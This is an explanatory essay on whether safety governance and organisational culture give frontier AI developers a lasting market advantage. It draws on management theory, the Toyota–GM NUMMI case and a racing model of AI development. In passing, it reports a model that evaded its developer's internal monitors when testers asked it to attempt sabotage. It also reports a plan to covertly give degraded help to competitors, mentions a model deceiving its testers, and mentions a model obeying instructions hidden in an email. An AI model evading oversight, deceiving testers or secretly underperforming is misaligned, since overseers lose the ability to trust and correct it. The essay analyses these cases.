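# Whether governance and organisational culture give AI developers a lasting competitive advantage

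## What governance, culture and lasting advantage mean for an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies compete with them. These companies also spend money and staff time on work that does not by itself make a model more capable, including testing for dangerous abilities, guarding against theft, and debating who should have access to what. People disagree about whether doing this work well gives a company a lasting lead over its rivals. The dispute draws on two older fields, the study of safety in hazardous industries and business strategy, which both use words such as "culture" and "advantage" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

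### From training to release

A developer makes a model by running a very large computation over text, images and code, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts that material well. Further training enables it to answer questions or carry out tasks. Engineers save and test intermediate versions, and the company's staff usually use the model before customers do. To release the model, the developer can keep it on its own servers and sell access, or publish it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

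Someone in the company can decide to wait at any of these points. Many developers have set out in advance when they would wait in a safety framework, a published policy that ties model capabilities to required safeguards and release decisions. The frameworks commonly provide for testing during training, before deployment and after it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

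OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 is one example. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous capability before releasing it. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also apply safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to use. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

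On the night of 6 August, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It later made internal use conditional on Astra passing an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model stays within what people have authorised it to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out a plan to give the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first. The general release followed on 3 September, 27 days after the company announced the pause. All this is OpenAI's own account, and the August announcement does not indicate how much work stopped.

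A developer keeps some control over a model after release, at least when the model runs on the developer's own servers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring every external use in which Astra operates software tools. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage, so this last check is imperfect. A developer that publishes open weights gives up the check entirely, because it cannot recall a file that other people have downloaded.

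Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans may proceed. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards. But if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger rivals' models already pose, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Trust is a body of financially disinterested trustees who can choose some of Anthropic's directors. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, notes that the reports let the company signal that it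 thinks industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even while it proceeds.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before a model with critical capabilities goes on general release. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside reviewer called the governance section thin and noted that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment.

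### A policy and the ability to carry it out

Governance capacity is an organisation's ability to make, enforce and revise decisions about risk, including decisions to delay or stop. A safety framework states an intention to do those things, and a developer can fall short of it in routine ways. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and listed the lapses, which it still publishes with the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Staff finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they could have underestimated it. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

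A company that finds and publishes its own lapses has some governance capacity. Anthropic's response to the missed deadline is less reassuring, because it partly consisted of lengthening the testing interval from three months to six. Its stated reason, that rushing makes testing worse, is fair. But an outsider relying only on the document could not easily tell whether Anthropic had learned from experience or loosened its commitment.

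Outsiders can mostly see only a developer's published framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), external assessment of whether developers comply with their frameworks remains limited, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised audits exist. The report also cites research that found companies kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

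A high score for a safety framework does not show that the company has the culture it describes, either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored frameworks against a list of criteria, including whether the company has a strong risk culture. It gave one company 75% on that criterion because the company's framework describes embedding "risk-aware practices" in the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers.

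Organisational culture here means the shared assumptions and habits that shape what staff do when no rule or manager tells them what to do. Safety culture is the part that shapes how people notice hazards, report them and weigh them against other goals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes a rough scale of safety culture from safety researchers and applies it to AI companies. The scale runs from "pathological" organisations, where people meet bad news with blame and denial, through reactive, bureaucratic and proactive ones, to high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Researchers developed the idea of the high-reliability organisation in older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Frontier AI Auditing* advises auditors to check whether staff look for hidden weaknesses before an incident exposes them, and to treat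 the existence of a policy as only a start.

The distinction matters because an organisation can have safety paperwork without safe practice. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reviewed disasters including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Some people at NASA and its contractors already knew that the rubber seals were a hazard, but the organisation did not act on this knowledge. Kroll and colleagues see several of the same preconditions across the information technology industry: permanent rush, a culture of "no bad news", and risk procedures performed for their own sake. They argue from these similarities and did not measure the culture of any frontier developer.

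Operating experience is what an organisation has learned from running its systems, including from failures and near misses. Some of it is recorded in manuals and test suites. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully write down or hand over, such as an engineer's sense of which odd log entries need urgent attention. A company can have plenty of operating experience but a bad safety culture if its staff see near misses that nobody wants to hear about. It can also have a good culture but weak governance capacity if people speak up and no one has the authority to stop a launch.

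### When a lead becomes a lasting advantage

A firm has a competitive advantage when it gets better results than its rivals from something they are not doing or do not have. Releasing the best model of the season is an advantage, but it may be gone by the next season. An advantage is lasting if the better results persist after rivals have tried to copy their source. No fixed number of years makes a lead lasting. A company could hold first place for three years because nobody had seriously tried to catch up, then lose it within months once somebody did.

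The standard tests for telling a lasting advantage from a temporary one come from the management scholar Jay Barney. In "Organizational Culture" (1986), he argued that a firm's culture can produce lasting superior financial performance only if it is valuable, rare and hard for others to imitate. In "Firm Resources and Sustained Competitive Advantage" (1991), he extended the tests to all resources and added a fourth, that rivals cannot get the same result with a substitute. A resource that passes only some of the tests may still give a firm a lead, though probably a temporary one.

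Barney's 1986 argument implies that a firm typically cannot gain a lasting advantage by setting out to acquire the right culture. If a deliberate programme of change can produce that culture, competitors can run the programme too. On this view, the firms that profit are mostly the ones that already had the right culture.

Critics have objected that the theory can be circular. If "valuable" just means "improves the firm's performance", then valuable resources improve performance by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. To avoid this, researchers have to measure value separately, for example by contracts won or accidents avoided. Barney also means value to the firm, so a safeguard that spares the public a disaster but earns the company nothing fails his first test, even though it may be well worth having.

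Three things that a careful AI developer might own show how the tests work. The scores are judgments, and some are arguable.

| | Valuable to the firm | Rare | Costly to copy | Hard to substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Only if staff carry it out | No | No | No |
| Experienced incident team | Yes, once incidents happen | Perhaps, for now | Partly | Partly |
| Habit of speaking up | Only if managers act on it | Probably | Yes | Partly |

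The framework fails the test of rarity. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced one, more than half of them during that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Copying the text is easy, and Anthropic wants rivals to borrow from its version. Its strategy, which it calls a race to the top, is to succeed with safer practices so that rivals adopt them too. Even if the strategy does good, a document written for others to imitate is unlikely to provide a lasting advantage. A rival could also offer customers an independent audit or compliance with a statute instead of a framework.

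An incident team takes over when a model does something harmful or an attacker gets in. If its members have worked through a dozen real cases together, a rival can hire some of them for their general skill, but their knowledge of how the old employer's systems fail and whom to call there will not carry over. The rival can therefore reproduce the team only slowly and in part. It could also use automated checks in place of some human vigilance, as OpenAI does in monitoring Astra, at what the company calls "significant compute cost". A richer rival could buy more of this monitoring. The team therefore seems to provide a real advantage, but one that might shrink over a few years.

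The habit of speaking up is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them more than one recipient to choose from, promises protection from retaliation and sends the board quarterly updates. Another company could adopt the same rules in a week. But whether a junior engineer there would then hold up a launch depends on what happened to the last person who did. Rules can't supply that history, which is roughly why culture is hard to copy. If Kroll and colleagues are right about how common "no bad news" is, the habit is also rare. So it does best on the tests that the framework fails. It is weakest in the first column, because a warning is only worth something to the firm if managers act on it, and doing so may delay the firm by weeks.

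### The market and the four positions

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, about ten weeks after OpenAI released the original GPT-6 Astra. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so public rankings give only a rough idea of how far apart developers are.

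Leads this short directly affect how much care a company thinks it can take. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead", though the company can still choose to pause in other circumstances.

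Four positions on what decides the contest recur among people who follow the industry:

- A company that governs itself well, takes safety seriously and learns from operating its models builds a lead that rivals can neither buy nor copy.
- Care costs time, and in a market that moves this fast the company that takes less of it wins.
- Computing power, capital and access to customers settle the order, and differences in how companies govern themselves are too small to change it.
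- Care pays only when regulators, courts, insurers or large customers make carelessness expensive for everyone.

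## The case that careful organisations build a lead rivals cannot copy

Anthropic's leaders are the most public advocates of the idea that careful companies can win in the market. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, founded the company in 2021 with five other former OpenAI employees. Former employees interviewed by Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* said the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leadership did not take safety seriously enough. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Daniela Amodei told the audience at Nasdaq that a "safety-first" culture was much of what set the company apart from other technology firms.

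### The race to the top as a business plan

A spokesperson for Anthropic told Nolan that the race to the top is meant "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Dario Amodei accepted in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that the plan works only if rivals copy it. His example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It had drawn many recruits to Anthropic, and he asked them to explain their choice to the employers they had turned down. Interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere, so Anthropic lost that advantage and had to come up with something new.

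On this account, a company can keep its lead even if rivals copy each of its safer practices, as long as it remains able to find the next one early and carry it out well. Defenders of this view think that ability benefits the company in several ways.

One way a careful developer could build such a lead is by earning customers' trust. A bank that lets a model work on its accounts can lose money when the model invents a figure or obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. Daniela Amodei has argued that no customer asks for a less safe product, and has compared Anthropic's publication of its models' failures to a carmaker publishing crash tests. The car industry offers some evidence that buyers pay for a good reputation, though it concerns quality more than safety. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Toyota and General Motors jointly ran a factory that made nearly identical cars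 for both brands. Helper and Henderson (2014) report that the cars with a Toyota badge sold for over 20% more, presumably because of Toyota's reputation.

A mission may also attract and keep staff who could work anywhere. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) describes something similar in drug research. In the 1980s, advances in biology made it possible to aim drugs at the mechanisms of a disease instead of testing compounds by trial and error. To do this, a company needed scientists who published and went to conferences like academics but still produced knowledge that led to drugs. Merck was the best-known company to manage this. Companies where a scientist's career depended on standing in the wider scientific community won significantly more patents, yet the practice spread slowly even though people across the industry agreed that it worked.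 A frontier developer that lets its staff publish safety research makes a comparable bargain. But unlike Merck's biology, which fed directly into drugs, safety research need not contribute to anything a developer can sell.

Safety research sometimes produces commercially valuable techniques, and training from human feedback is the standard example. People compare pairs of answers from a model. The developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then trains the first model to score well on that prediction. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Dario Amodei among them, published an influential version in 2017. They wanted a way to give a system goals that nobody can easily write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI, which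 the Amodeis had by then left, used the method in ChatGPT and was the first company to profit from it. Every large developer soon adopted the technique, so the example is better evidence that safety research can be valuable than that the value lasts.

Finally, early care may save repairs later. A developer that catches a model deceiving its testers can change the training. If customers find the problem after they have built products on the model, the developer has to fix it while the model is in use, and some customers will have left. Toyota ran its factories on this principle, asking workers to fix defects where they arose. In 1986 its Takaoka plant needed 16 hours for a standard set of assembly work that took GM's plant at Framingham, Massachusetts, 31 hours. Takaoka also had 45 assembly defects per 100 cars, against Framingham's 130. Comparing two plants cannot isolate the cause, but it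 shows that a more careful plant can also be faster.

### Thompson's version, in which belief is the asset

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thinks that safety gives Anthropic an advantage, but he describes it in less flattering terms in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026). He writes that Anthropic and OpenAI had together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, and that open-weight developers, mostly Chinese, then released free imitations of them. In his account, a developer can escape this by owning the direct relationship with users. Their daily work supplies training data that improves the product, so they move more of their work onto it. The developer then has good commercial reasons to keep user data, steer people towards its own tools and refuse to help would-be competitors.

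When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it made two decisions that fit this description. It began keeping all user data for 30 days, which it said was necessary to stop people from getting round the model's safeguards. It also announced that Fable would give weaker help to anyone building frontier language models, without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and justified it as a way to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. After objections, it dropped the secrecy, and Fable now openly passes such requests to an older model.

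Thompson argues that the safety reasons Anthropic gives work "because, to Anthropic, they aren't justifications", meaning that the company sincerely believes them. He had made the same point a few days earlier in a newsletter, which Reece (2026) quoted on his blog. Thompson saw a hard-nosed decision to cut off competitors, while Anthropic's employees and supporters saw a regrettable decision that kept responsible people in charge. Staff who believe this will carry out an aggressive business policy with a clear conscience. Thompson contrasts them with the staff of OpenAI, which he describes as a research lab that became a consumer company by accident, was divided over its purpose, and lost a great deal of talent to Anthropic. He compares Anthropic most closely to Apple, which he says has always presented self-serving decisions as good for users, and was often right. He writes that he both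 respects and fears this alignment of talent, mission and business.

If Thompson is right, a rival can copy a data policy but cannot order its staff to believe in it. However, the advantage he describes is belief in safety, and a company whose staff believe in safety can still misjudge the risks. Shared conviction may even make them slower to notice the mistake. Thompson interprets events without measuring anything, so his account of who joined and who left needs checking against hiring and retention figures.

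Some people who care a lot about AI risk do not share the belief. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes a milder view, calling the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. "Relatively strong" might be enough for the commercial argument, since buyers and recruits choose among the companies that exist, but even the safest of those companies may not be safe enough for the public.

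### Why money buys these things slowly

A rich rival can hire engineers and rent computers, but it cannot buy the trust of another firm's customers. Management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool (1989) make this point in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*. A firm has to earn trust itself, through a history of honest dealing. Dierickx and Cool compare such an asset to the water in a bathtub. Management can open the tap at once by spending more, but the level rises only gradually, and meanwhile some water leaks away.

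A firm cannot always build a resource in half the time by spending twice as fast. Dierickx and Cool call this effect time-compression diseconomies. They illustrate it with an English lord who tells an American that a lawn as fine as his takes good soil, seed and fertiliser, and five centuries of regular watering and mowing. They also give the example of research, where a steady programme usually yields more know-how than a crash programme that spends twice as much a year for half as long. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* presents a formal model in which extra effort brings diminishing returns, so a firm pays more the faster it develops a resource. An AI developer can likewise hire a hundred people for an incident team at once, but it cannot give them three years' experience of incidents in a few months.

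Other features of these assets can widen the gap. A firm that already knows a lot often learns more from new evidence. Some assets also depend on one another. For example, a company with few customers receives few reports of odd behaviour, which makes it harder to improve its tests.

Dierickx and Cool warn that when an asset takes a long time to build and also decays fast, a firm will find it extremely hard to stay ahead. This matters a great deal for AI, because much of what a developer's staff know about the failures of one model may be useless two models later. The argument for a lasting lead therefore holds only if the valuable part of the asset is the part that decays more slowly, such as staff's habits and customers' trust.

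A rival also has to know what to copy. In *Uncertain Imitability*, Lippman and Rumelt (1982) model an industry that firms enter one after another without knowing how efficient they will be. Some firms keep earning more than others, even though no firm is large or has market power. Outsiders see the high profits but stay out because they might turn out to be inefficient. The same uncertainty could protect Anthropic. Its success might come from its safety culture, an early bet on coding tools, or a few exceptional people, and a rival that copied the wrong one would gain nothing. But the uncertainty also weakens the argument, because if competitors cannot tell whether Anthropic's culture caused its success, its admirers cannot either.

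Suppose that a rival does know what to copy, wants to, and has the money. Gibbons and Henderson think it may still fail, because the practices that matter often rest on promises nobody can write into a contract. Economists call these relational contracts: informal agreements that people keep because breaking them would cost more in the long run. Take a manager who promises that nobody will suffer for holding up a launch over a safety worry. Let C be what the manager gains in each period by keeping the promise, D the one-off gain from breaking it, and P the gain in every later period once staff have stopped trusting the manager, where D is greater than C and C is greater than P. Let r be the rate at which the manager discounts the future, which is higher for an impatient manager or one who may soon leave. Keeping the promise pays when

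C + C/r > D + P/r, which is the same as r < (C − P)/(D − C).

In Gibbons and Henderson's simplest case, C is 1, D is 2 and P is 0, so the promise holds for any r below 1. If a competitor announces a launch and D, the payoff from rushing, rises to 6, the promise holds only if r is below 0.2. A manager whose r is 0.3 would have kept the promise before the announcement but would break it afterwards. Gibbons and Henderson cite evidence of this pattern from the oil industry, where governments nationalised foreign-owned assets 98 times between 1960 and 2006. Governments were more likely to do so when the oil price was high, because breaking their agreements was then most profitable. By the same logic, a culture of care is least dependable when the gain from rushing is large, which is also when a developer most needs it.

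Even a promise that everyone believes may be unclear. Workers on Toyota's assembly lines can pull a rope, the andon cord, to call a supervisor to a problem, and doing so may stop the whole line. Workers can break the unwritten agreement about its use by never pulling it, out of fear, or by pulling it to get a rest. Supervisors can break it by punishing a worker who was right to pull the cord, or by using workers' suggestions to cut their jobs. No manual can specify every problem that justifies pulling the cord. While people are still learning the agreement, each side also has trouble telling whether the other has misunderstood it or is cheating. An engineer who delays a model over an ambiguous test result and the manager who has to decide how to react are in much the same position.

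### General Motors and the Fremont plant

GM's attempt to learn from Toyota is the best-documented case of a rich company failing to copy a better-run one. In the early 1980s GM closed its factory at Fremont, California, which had been among its least productive. Unexcused absence often exceeded 20%, the union had a backlog of over 1,000 grievances, and one of the union's senior members described relations with management as an "ongoing war". The factory reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture through which GM hoped to learn Toyota's methods. Toyota agreed to rehire the entire union leadership, and 99% of the assembly workers had worked for GM at Fremont. With almost the same workforce, the plant reached productivity and quality comparable to those of Toyota's factories in Japan.

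Toyota's managers worked to earn trust. In 1987 and 1988 NUMMI ran at under 65% of capacity, which would have meant layoffs at most American car plants. The company had promised not to lay anyone off, so it sent workers to training classes, gave them maintenance work it had previously paid contractors to do, and had some help design the production process for the next model. Union officials began to suggest ways to cut costs.

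GM could see all of this in full, and it had money. Between 1980 and 1985 it spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than Toyota and Honda were then worth together. Its managers at first misread what they saw. Jeffrey Liker, a professor who advised GM, recalled that a vice president told one manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make a GM plant look the same. The manager knew he could not photograph trust between workers and management. Some GM plants installed the andon cord, but in some of them supervisors yelled at workers who pulled it. At a parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, managers asked workers for suggestions and trained them to chart defects. The workers produced a great many suggestions and charts, but management had assigned nobody to read them, and the workers soon gave up.

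Workers also had reason to doubt that GM was sincere. In 1984, while GM was proposing teamwork to the union, a leaked internal memo suggested that the company planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. In 1991, after heavy losses, the chief executive announced plans to close 21 plants and eliminate 74,000 jobs. Toyota's methods were not in place across most of GM until well into the 2000s. They spread largely through managers trained at NUMMI and at Saturn, GM's own experimental car company, who gradually moved through the firm. GM's share of the American market fell from 46% in 1980 to 20% by 2009, the year the company went bankrupt. Helper and Henderson blame GM's early denial of the threat as well as its later trouble in building relational contracts, so on their account the difficulty of copying Toyota's methods explains only part of the delay.

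This strongly supports the idea that neither money nor close observation is enough. But NUMMI also suggests how copying can succeed. The culture at Fremont changed within a few years, with nearly the same workforce, once managers who already understood the system had real authority. AI researchers and managers often move between companies, and Anthropic began when a group left OpenAI together. A rival that hired a whole team and gave it real authority might do much better than GM did with photographs. A young company would also start without GM's decades of hostility towards its own workers.

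### How long good practice lasts

Case studies like this one don't establish whether management caused the difference. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this directly in 28 plants belonging to 17 large textile firms in India from 2008 to 2010. The researchers gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with plants that had not received the full programme. The consultants introduced routines such as recording defects, tracking stock and maintaining machines on a schedule. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year.

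Nine years after the experiment, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned and found that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but a large gap still separated them from the comparison plants (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but few had spread between firms. The treated firms seemed to use more looms and fewer workers, although the researchers could not rule out chance for either difference.

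Better management raised performance, and after nine years competitors had mostly not adopted it, even though an outside consultancy could teach it in months. That fits the view that good practice spreads easily within a company but poorly between companies. But the experiment was not designed to test whether competitors could copy the practices, and perhaps few tried. The firms also made cloth, in an industry where a poorly run mill can survive for years. The firms dropped half of the practices, which is a warning to any company that relies on its culture. Among the most common reasons were that a manager had left or that the directors had no time for the practice.

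In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of MIT described a way that firms lose good practices without deciding to, which they call the capability trap. A team's output depends on how many hours it works and how much it gets done per hour, and output per hour falls unless people spend time on maintenance, training and better methods. When managers demand more, the quickest response is to take time away from these activities.

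In an invented example, a team works 40 hours a week, 32 on production and 8 on upkeep, and makes one unit per hour of production. When it drops the upkeep, weekly output jumps from 32 units to 40. If productivity then falls by 5% a month, output slips below 32 units in the fifth month and below 22 after a year. Going back to 8 hours of upkeep would first cut it further, to about 17. Few managers with a target to meet will choose that, so the team works longer hours and cuts more corners. Repenning and Sterman add that managers often misread the early jump as a sign that the staff had been slacking, and press harder the next time.

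A frontier developer does upkeep when it repairs unreliable tests, investigates near misses that did no harm, or teaches new staff why a check exists. The trap protects a careful company in a way that the other theories leave out. A careless rival may understand exactly what it should do and still be unable to get through the months of lower output that come before any improvement, particularly when it is behind. How much this protects the careful company depends on how quickly neglect does its damage. In the example above, the team that cut upkeep was ahead for four months, and an AI developer can release a new model in less time than that.

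### Barney's objection

Most of this argument relies on Barney's tests for a lasting advantage, but Barney also supplied the most awkward objection to it, which is that if one firm can deliberately acquire a culture, others can too. By that reasoning, if the Amodeis could design a safety culture, Meta could as well.

Defenders can reply that Anthropic was careful from the start. According to Nolan, it had a safety team before it had a product, and it drew most of its early employees from people already worried about AI. This reply fits Barney's theory and may save the argument in Anthropic's case, but it makes the advantage more like a fortunate start than a strategy. It also offers little to an established company that wants to become more careful.

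Dierickx and Cool suggest another reply, that a rival may be able to acquire the culture, but not quickly. GM fits this well, since it did eventually copy Toyota, but Chevrolet's quality rankings began to approach those of Toyota and Honda only in 2012, after Toyota had led for about three decades. Barney replied in *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* that one must also count what a firm spends building such an asset. If years of testing, delayed launches and safety salaries cost Anthropic as much as its reputation brings in, the reputation earns it no superior return.

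A competitor might also avoid the problem by finding a substitute. Dierickx and Cool give the example of Xerox, whose large network of repair staff helped it dominate the photocopier market. Canon designed copiers that needed less service, so it did not have to match that network. Automated monitoring, of the kind OpenAI uses on Astra, might one day substitute for a careful developer's experience.

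## The case that care loses to speed

Trust, habits and experience take years to build up, and people who hold the second position doubt that an AI developer has that long. They argue that precautions take time, because researchers and computers testing one model can't be used to build the next, and because a test is only worth running if the company will wait for the result. They also argue that speed decides which developer succeeds, because customers, investors and recruits go to whoever has the best model now. If both claims are true, a careful developer either falls behind or drops its precautions. OpenAI replaced Astra with a newer version about ten weeks after releasing it, so an extra month of testing could take up much of the period in which a model is its developer's best.

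Care could lose to speed even if no developer is reckless. All developers could prefer an industry in which everyone takes care, and each could still gain by taking slightly less care than the others.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea as a simple game in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

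A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

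In an example where e is 1, team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, and each knows the other's. If both choose total safety, A wins with a score (capability minus safety) of −0.2 to B's −0.4. But B could win by lowering its safety to 0.7, which would raise its score to −0.1. A would then cut its own safety, and the two would keep cutting until A's safety was down to 0.2. A's score would then be 0.6, which B could not beat even with no precautions, so A would win with an 80% chance of disaster.

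In general, the leader's safety level settles at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is enmity. If A's safety level is s, B must take Δ less care to overtake, which gives B a payoff of s − Δ. Letting A win gives B s(1 − e). These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If enmity in the example falls to 0.5, A can raise its safety level to 0.4, and if it falls to 0.2, A can be completely safe.

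In the racing model, the more capable team wins, and its lead determines how careful it can remain. Anthropic likewise promises to delay a model only while it has "a significant lead". This makes it harder to argue that care creates the lead, because in the model the lead has to come first.

But if A refuses to go below a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.3, and B can win with a safety level just under 0.3. A then loses the race, but the chance of disaster is just over 70%, compared with 80% if A had cut its precautions to stay ahead. This assumes that B fears a disaster as much as A does. If B ignored the danger and took no precautions, a win for B would make disaster certain, and A could reasonably argue that it had to win. Whether racing is defensible therefore depends heavily on how A judges its rival.

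Teams often know less than this. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. Consider two teams with µ and e both at 1. If both start at total safety, a team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 60%, and its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, which disappears only when both reach 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so the least capable teams take the most risk.

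The chance of disaster under the paper's formulas, with µ at 1, is as follows:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger. Extra teams can instead lower it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to come first in a large field. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Published rankings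 of AI models give teams this kind of knowledge.

Teams gain less from cutting corners when capability counts for more. With two hostile teams and µ at 3, the three figures fall to 0%, 15% and 30%.

The racing model has a single finish line and one winner, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models at the same time and release new ones every few months. It also assumes that a precaution benefits a team only by lowering the chance of disaster, which defenders of careful companies deny.

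### If care repays part of its cost

The following extension is an illustration with invented numbers and is not in the paper. Suppose that each unit of care returns r units of score, perhaps because customers pay more for a reliable model and the developer spends the money on computing power. The score becomes c − (1 − r)s, and A beats B when

(1 − r)(A's safety − B's safety) < A's capability − B's capability.

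If the two teams are equally capable, the more careful one wins only when r is above 1, meaning that care gains it more than it loses. If the careful team starts ahead, it can win with a lower r. With capabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B again, and safety levels of 0.7 and 0.2, A wins if r is above 0.6. If A instead starts 0.1 behind B in capability, r has to be above 1.2.

A smaller return can still make the race safer, because it makes cutting corners less rewarding. With µ at 1, the two hostile teams that know nobody's capability choose a safety level of 0.5 when r is 0, about 0.67 when r is 0.25, and total safety once r reaches 0.5. The danger is then gone, but neither team has gained on the other, since both are equally careful. A return that every developer can earn is good for the public but gives no developer a lead. For a lasting advantage, A needs a return that B cannot get,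 such as one that depends on trust A has spent years earning.

A constant r is also too generous. The first precautions probably bring a good return, because they catch faults that customers would notice. Later ones, such as safeguards against a rare but catastrophic misuse, may bring in nothing. Suppose the return is 1.5s − s², so care changes the score by 0.5s − s². This net effect is highest at s = 0.25, falls to zero at s = 0.5 and is negative beyond that. A developer at 0.4 would beat an equally capable one that took no precautions, but would lose to one at 0.25, which takes only as much care as customers will pay for.

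In a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei was describing companies whose business model conflicts with their values when he made a much-quoted remark: "Either you betray your own values or you become irrelevant." The remark sounds like an admission that care loses when it is quoted without the sentence before it, which TechRadar's *'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'* includes. Chang had asked why Anthropic bet on coding and business customers, and Amodei answered that consumer products reward engagement and even addiction, while businesses want a supplier they can trust for years.

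In the illustration's terms, Amodei looked for the market with the highest r. He said this left Anthropic with fewer hard choices, though still some. In the same interview he said that withholding the Mythos model from general release had hurt the company commercially, so Anthropic evidently takes more care than customers pay for.

### Whether a delay compounds

If models help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, a developer that pauses also loses some of the help it would have had with the next model. In June 2026 Amodei estimated the productivity gain from AI at 20 to 30%, up from 10 to 15% a year earlier. At that pace, a developer three months behind would have had only about three percentage points less help than the leader. But in September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly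 the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. The June figures therefore probably understate the effect by now.

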